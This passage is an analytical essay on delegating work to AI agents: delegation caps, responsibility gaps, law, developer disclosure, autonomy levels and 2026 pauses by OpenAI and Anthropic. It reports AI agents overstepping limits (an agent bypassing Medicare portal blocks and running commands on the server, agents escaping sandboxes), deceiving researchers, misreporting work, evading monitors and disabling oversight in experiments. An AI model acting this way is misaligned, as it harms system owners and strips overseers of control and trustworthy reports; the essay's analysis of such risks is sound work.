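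Economists have extended the theory to cover some of this uncertainty. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that a single cap for all agents remains best when the principal doesn't know their preferences, provided large errors do sufficiently more harm than small ones. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops the assumption that the principal knows how common each kind of case is. In its basic solution, the agent can take one fixed default action or choose from a separate range whose limits are random. *Random Cap* (2026) also randomises the limit, but its result relies on squared losses and a constant disagreement between principal and agent, and the paper presents it as a benchmark rather than a universal rule. These papers strengthen the case for setting a limit on AI agents, but they don't show where a shop should set one.

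Losses can also be far larger than in the model, where the worst a refund agent can do is refund too much for a lamp. A real agent can send the customer database to a stranger. Suppose the agent saves $3 per case but causes $50,000 of damage in one case out of 10,000. The damage averages $5 per case, so delegating loses the shop an average of $2 per case. The shop probably wouldn't notice during testing, because 3,000 runs have about a 74% chance of containing no disaster. By the 3/n rule, it would take 30,000 runs without a disaster to show that disasters are rarer than one in 10,000. A cap on payments wouldn't prevent this kind of loss, because leaking the database involves no payment.

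Human agents tend to make different mistakes from each other, but copies of a model may all make the same one. Suppose a fraudster invents a story that fools 5% of employees. If he tries it on 100 shops, about five will pay. If all 100 shops use the same model, the story might have a 5% chance of fooling all of them and a 95% chance of fooling none. The average loss is the same, but an insurer that could easily cover five claims might not survive 100. Real copies don't behave quite so uniformly, because their instructions differ and models choose their words partly at random.

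The risk is still serious because so many products share a model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They warn that one faulty update could affect many products at once. They also see a possible advantage, since evaluators can focus on a few models.

### What an employee knows without being told

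A principal could avoid any disagreement by writing what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that people practically never manage this because they can't imagine every situation, writing everything down takes too much effort, and a court couldn't verify some of the conditions. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

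Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that these gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". On this view, the shop that told its agent to clear the queue by evening made an ordinary mistake, and even a better instruction would have been incomplete.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human mover, using an example from earlier research. The robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. When a vase appears in its path, it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that breaking other people's things is wrong, and that she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job or reputation. Shared norms and law fill the gap in her contract. The two researchers conjecture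 that any robust way of getting AI systems to do what people want will also have to draw on such outside norms.

Unlike the robot of 2018, which knew nothing about vases, a language model has learned a great deal about what people consider acceptable. That makes it much better at filling gaps in its instructions, which is probably the main reason people can give an agent a one-paragraph goal. But the mover avoids the vase both because she knows the norm and because she cares about the consequences of breaking it. An agent pays no damages and has no career to lose, so its developers have to train it to respect the norm. The attack on Hugging Face, where agents recognised a limit and crossed it anyway, suggests that agents are better at knowing norms than at respecting them.

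Norms also conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what the mover should do if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people need and she can't deliver it in time without breaking the vase, or if the vase is sacred to those same people.

Economics also explains how rewarding people for a measurable result can lead to worse work. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, they may neglect everything the test doesn't measure, so a fixed salary can be better. A garage that paid mechanics for each repair would encourage them to recommend unnecessary ones. The shop might likewise get better decisions by giving its agent no target for closed cases, even though those are easy to count.

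### Is anyone responsible?

If the mover breaks the vase, its owner knows whom to blame, but this is less obvious with an AI agent. Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for this difficulty in 2004, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his argument. Manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but it is hard to blame them for what a machine does if they can't foresee or control it. Society then has to ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

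Chan and colleagues reject the conclusion because they think a system's agency does not make people less responsible. They point out that the law can already hold principals responsible for what their agents do, for instance when an employer negligently hires someone who then causes harm. They also want to look beyond individuals, because a developer who releases a system too early may be responding to commercial pressure or a company's culture.

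Their reply seems right about foresight. A shop can't predict which customer its agent will wrongly refuse, but if tests show a 1% error rate, it can expect about 100 wrong decisions in 10,000. Someone who knowingly accepts that rate can't claim to be surprised by the errors. But the reply doesn't settle which person or company is responsible, and several may have contributed. The model's developer trained it, another company may have built the harness, the shop wrote the instructions and connected the tools, and an employee may have clicked "approve".

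Blaming the employee is often unfair, even if it would be convenient. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a distinction the economists Aghion and Tirole drew between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out in practice. An employee who has 20 seconds per refund and no time to open the photograph has formal authority but very little real authority.

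### Developers, deployers and users before the law

Krook, drawing mainly on criminal law in the United Kingdom, shows how the gap can arise in court. The law treats an AI system as software or property. The system has no legal personality and can't have a guilty mind, so a court can't convict it.

- **The user** is the person who gives the agent its task. In the UK, someone who encourages or assists a crime can be guilty of it as if they had committed it themselves, but generally only if they intended to help, although some offences require only recklessness. A user who asks for something legal, and whose agent breaks the law to achieve it, may have had no such intention.
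- **The developer** made the agent but usually knows nothing about the particular task. It is therefore hard to show that anyone at the company intended or foresaw the crime.
- **The deployer** is the business that offers the agent to others, like the refund shop. Negligent hiring is the closest comparison, and it suggests asking whether the shop took reasonable care in choosing, testing and limiting its agent. This is an analogy, however, and courts may not adopt it.

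A court may need to decide little about the software involved in a crime, as a 2023 case in England shows. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. According to Krook, the judge didn't decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on the liability of the company behind it.

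Krook proposes strict liability, without proof of intention, for users who take commonly known risks. People who knowingly get around an agent's safeguards would face separate offences, and developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. This would close much of the gap, but a small shop could then be liable for an agent it had tested with reasonable care.

Civil claims may be simpler. The customer with the broken lamp bought it from the shop, so she would presumably claim her refund from the shop, whether a person or an agent had refused it. Whether the shop could then recover the money from the agent's developer would probably depend on their contract.

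### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The portal also blocked some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks.

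Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. Without an account or password, the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

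OpenAI took 83 days to notify anyone in Australia of the breach. For up to 54 of those days, nobody at OpenAI had recorded it. The company found the breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it by 12 August. It then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public a few days later.

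OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough." Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more.

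OpenAI has since changed its procedure. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, it now monitors models in training in real time, and it reported a later incident to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours.

Responsibility was unusually easy to assign here. OpenAI had developed the agent, set its task and run it, so it couldn't blame a customer or supplier, and it didn't try to. The portal's age and its owner's failure to notice the intrusion hardly excuse it. Even so, legal consequences seem unlikely. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article's claim about the law isn't a court's finding. When reporters asked Albanese whether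 OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or refusing independent checks of their models. It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

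An offence of this kind would largely answer Matthias's argument, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone foresaw the particular act. Much would depend on what counts as reasonable steps. Reporting duties also need careful design. Companies that search their records thoroughly will find more incidents, so heavy penalties for every reported incident would discourage searching. The review seems to account for this, since companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

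### What developers disclose

A shop that wants to take reasonable care has to find out how an agent behaves before buying it. Staufer and colleagues searched the information publicly available as of 31 December 2025 for eight facts about the safety and evaluation of each of their 30 agents. They found nothing on 135 of the 240 facts.

| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Number of agents out of 30 |
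|---|---|
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| No documented guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |
| No documented way to stop the agent | 4 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

Where information is missing, the company may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues used only public sources and what developers told them. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some companies may also have published more since. Still, an unpublished test is of little use to a buyer unless the developer shares it privately.

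Disclosure varied widely. Only Claude Code had information on all eight points, while two other agents had it on just one. Business platforms, which a shop would most likely use for refunds, had the largest share of gaps, at 66%. Many of them report compliance with general data security standards instead, but the shop can learn little from that about whether the agent will refund one lamp or two.

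Part of the difficulty is that nobody sees the whole system. HubSpot, for instance, sells a platform where businesses set up their own agents using OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will use an agent for, while the customers can't inspect the model. A safety report on the model alone may give buyers false assurance, because the risk also depends on the tools and permissions each business adds.

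The Index covers only products that the public can use. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so it wouldn't have been included.

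## Can the benefits be had with less autonomy?

A shop that can't find out how an agent behaves can still decide how much to leave to it. Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems on five levels by how much control the model has over the program, and argue that developers should not build systems at the highest level. They collected the benefits and harms that research papers, product pages and news articles attribute to agents, grouped them under 14 values, and judged how more autonomy affects each value. The table shows six of these values.

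| Value | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Effect of more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | An agent guides a blind person on a busy staircase | Agents replace employees, or people rely on them too much | More benefit and more risk |
| Efficiency | People finish more tasks and have more time for their families | Finding and repairing a chain of errors is slow and stressful | More benefit and more risk |
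| Relevance | Results suit each user | Personalised results reinforce a user's prejudices | More benefit and more risk |
| Safety | Robots defuse bombs or work in hazardous places | Actions that are safe individually cause harm together | Mainly more risk |
| Security | Tasks stay confidential | Attackers hijack an agent to reach the systems connected to it | Mainly more risk |
| Privacy | Only the agent's provider can see the task | A breach exposes several connected sources at once | Mainly more risk |

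They think equity and sustainability could both gain and suffer from more autonomy. For the remaining six values, including accuracy and truthfulness, they see mainly more risk. Overall, they find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and many foreseeable harms. They think systems that leave people some control have a better balance of benefits and risks, though this depends on the task and on what the people actually do.

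They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a good argument for an independent check before an irreversible action. It applies less to a programming agent whose changes a developer can test and reverse.

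### Does the argument hold?

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and some are hard to follow. Mitchell and colleagues expect flexibility to grow with autonomy, yet they rate it only as a growing risk. Perhaps they count its benefits under assistance and efficiency. Their appendix lists benefits even at the highest level of autonomy, such as fully automating complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate problems. "No clear benefit" therefore seems to mean that the harms outweigh the benefits. To show that, they would need to know the size of both, and marketing material is a poor source for estimating benefits.

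Read literally, their highest level includes every programming agent, and it also describes current agents poorly. They predict in the appendix that a system at this level will act on fictional scenarios with no possibility of verification or correction. But when agents translated Bun into Rust, the compiler and the tests exposed many of the agents' mistakes, so writing code doesn't by itself put an agent beyond human control.

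Developers can also confine the code an agent writes, but imperfectly. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in open-source software and faults in OpenAI's own services, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

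The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in a separate review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A sandbox therefore does limit an agent, but its strength depends on how capable the agent is, and its owner may overestimate that strength.

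If full autonomy instead means that nobody can effectively limit, correct or stop an agent, the argument against it is much stronger and hardly depends on the 14 ratings. If the shop can switch its agent off but never needs to, the agent does the same work as it would without the switch. Apart from the cost of having someone ready to use it, the switch makes a difference only when someone uses it, so removing it helps only if people would mostly use it wrongly. They might, but that seems a small danger compared with being unable to stop an agent that is emptying the shop's account.

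The same reasoning doesn't apply to every limit. With a cap on refunds, for instance, a customer whose lamp is completely ruined gets too little money back. The argument supports keeping the power to stop and correct an agent, but how tight the everyday limits should be is a separate question.

### The case for full autonomy

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a definition closer to this second meaning. They adopt three levels of autonomy from a 1990 work on intelligent control: a system can pursue objectives that people set, adapt to changes in its environment, or develop its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. An ordinary programming agent isn't fully autonomous by this definition, because a person sets its goal.

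They give 12 arguments against such systems. Several of them, including bias, job losses and blind trust, apply equally to AI with little autonomy. As evidence of growing risk, they cite a count by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of AI incidents reported in the international media. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to over 600 from February 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. But the number of users and journalists' interest grew at the same time, and ChatGPT was then a chatbot, so the rise is weak evidence about the risks of autonomy.

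Their more relevant argument is that a system that can replace its objective might choose a harmful one, and people would then need some way to intervene. They cite experiments in which advanced models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal.

Adewumi and colleagues also discuss six counterarguments. The most practical is that people slow everything down, so removing them would speed up progress. At the company that tried to double its pull requests, human review didn't keep up, which gives this argument some support. Adewumi and colleagues reply that people would become redundant and lose their sense of value. That is a serious objection, but it doesn't dispute the gain in speed. A better reply might be that most of the delay comes from checking individual steps. A developer can drop many of those checks and still keep the power to stop the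 system.

Another counterargument is that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. Some philosophers draw this conclusion from Kant, for whom being autonomous means acting on universal moral principles instead of desires. Adewumi and colleagues answer that people are autonomous and often behave badly. The argument also uses "autonomous" in a different sense from the one used for AI agents, which can work without supervision and without following any moral principle.

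Mitchell and colleagues mention other hoped-for benefits of fully autonomous agents, such as helping researchers understand human intelligence or making up for human irrationality. Neither benefit obviously requires an agent that people cannot stop.

High autonomy is easier to defend where nobody could intervene in time. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so it isn't practical for operators to approve each turn a rover makes to avoid a rock. They still choose where the rover should go and can send it new orders the next day.

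### Leaving only some decisions open

The simplest way to reduce autonomy is to use a workflow in which fixed code handles most steps and the model decides only a few. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 refund cases, 6 in the 900 ordinary cases and 4 in the 100 unusual ones. If fixed code can decide the ordinary cases without error, the shop avoids 6 mistakes and keeps the agent's judgement for the unusual cases, where it is most useful.

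The shop gives up the agent's ability to notice unusual cases, and the customer with the late parcel and the broken lamp needed that ability. Most of the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed accepted a similar restriction.

Feng and colleagues keep the agent but vary the user's role. Each role in the table gives the user less control than the one above it.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene | What the user gives up |
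|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and code | Directs the whole task | Most of the time an agent could save on planning |
| Collaborator | Works on its share of a joint plan | Edits the plan and can take over any part | Time for frequent communication |
| Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Comments, requests changes or pauses the work | The ability to edit the work directly or take it over |
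| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or a consequential action needs approval | Approves, refuses or supplies a password | Influence over most of the smaller choices |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the log and can switch the agent off | Influence over how the work proceeds |

Feng and colleagues recommend the operator's role for experts doing high-stakes work and for people who want to learn a skill. They recommend the approver's role for tasks with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. They think the risks of the observer's role may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except when the agent works in a closed environment or the material is so complex that human intervention would demonstrably make the result worse. Even the observer keeps an emergency switch, so the agent isn't fully autonomous if that means no human can effectively limit it.

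A person's assigned role can differ from the control they actually have. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself is hardly riskier than one that needs only a simple approval first. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an approver may add less protection than the table suggests.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it interacts with users, and would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. To find the level, testers would first let the agent work alone, then give it more and more help until it reached a required success rate.

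This test would measure competence as well as autonomy. An agent that never asks for help but often fails wouldn't reach the required success rate on its own, so it wouldn't get the highest autonomy rating, even though nobody would be directing it in use. A buyer could mistake the lower rating for a sign of better human control.

### Systems that answer but don't act

A more radical alternative is an AI system that answers questions and takes no actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes one called "Scientist AI". A world model would produce theories to explain observations, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would take uncertainty into account instead of settling on one explanation, and the system would have no goals in the world. The shop could ask it how likely it is that a lamp broke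 in transit, but someone else would have to issue the refund.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system to check agents' actions. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the harness would block the action if that probability was too high. The shop would keep most of the benefits of an agent, but the agent's safety would depend on how accurate the estimates were. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea. The 2025 paper is a research plan, not a test of a finished system, so it doesn't show how much usefulness people would have to give up.

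The idea of a powerful AI that only advises is older than today's language models. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell compared such a tool to Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. He thought even a very capable AI could work this way, and would be much safer than an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued for a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. In his view, these services could together do whatever a single general agent could, including developing better AI.

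The writer Gwern Branwen objected to Karnofsky's idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He gave two reasons why agents would outperform tools and displace them:

- An agent can act immediately, while a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and carry it out. A company whose software acts by itself will be faster and cheaper than a competitor whose software only advises.
- An agent can also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. A system that has to accept whatever people give it learns less efficiently.

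Evidence from programming supports the first reason. Demirer and colleagues estimate that agents working alongside developers raised releases twice as much as autocomplete, which only makes suggestions. The history of language models also fits Branwen's title. A model that only produces text is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and developers turned it into an agent by adding a short loop of ordinary code. Anyone could do the same with a Scientist AI by connecting its answers to a program that acts on them. Building only tools is therefore a weak protection unless something also stops people from adding the loop.

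The second reason has less evidence. In November 2026, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is a large effect, but agents that help human researchers differ from an agent that directs its own learning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks models can't yet build their successors without human intervention but could soon be able to.

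Drexler's picture has also held up better than the success of agents might suggest. Agents have displaced simpler tools in much of programming, but many work within limits like those he described. Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed worked only in short stretches, and even the agents that translated Bun had narrow jobs.

If Branwen is right, companies will loosen those bounds wherever they cause delays, as Anthropic did when it replaced permission prompts with an automated check. But the argument gives much less reason to expect companies to drop limits that have almost no downside for them.

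### What developers gave up in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some speed or usefulness for safety, even though competition should make a developer reluctant to accept limits that its rivals don't share.

OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic did the same in August. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models learn from rewards. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, add that the company had expected its safety guardrails to make a pause unnecessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its incidents partly to the models' willingness to do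 harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Training with badly chosen rewards could strengthen that willingness, so pausing the riskiest environments makes sense.

OpenAI's September pause went further, because the company also stopped running its most capable models internally with tools. When it resumed these runs on 1 October, after 11 days, it barred the models from the internet. They could still choose their own steps, so OpenAI had restricted their access more than their autonomy.

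Late in September, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human assistance. But in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI gives a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users about the work it had done.

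This decision gave up a benefit of autonomy more directly than the others did. But it may not have been much of a sacrifice, because few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work. The decision was probably good for both safety and business.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity requests because the model is better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software faults. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, these limits make the new model less useful than the older GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work.

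The delay didn't solve every problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles in reports on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new model may still be more honest than GPT-6.1, since OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI released it without fully correcting this kind of fault. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, which makes it harder for people to control.

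Anthropic announced further restraint on 30 November. It had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the delay wasn't a response to any incident and had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its closest rival would lose half its lead in a six-week delay.

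Anthropic likewise warned investors in the filing for its share offering that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Its shares still had a record-breaking debut on Nasdaq. That counts against the view that any restraint severely harms a company facing competition, although nobody can know how investors would have valued Anthropic without the pauses. OpenAI's pauses in the same months may also have limited how far Anthropic's pauses set it back.

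Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) replies that the company has done so sometimes, but not always, and that by racing towards more powerful AI it encourages others to race too.

The pressure is easiest to see in the gap between what Amodei recommends and what his company will do alone. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has committed to 14 days, as an experiment it may extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself. Anthropic's waiting periods would then add up to 12 weeks,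 and those Amodei recommends to between 12 and 18 months.
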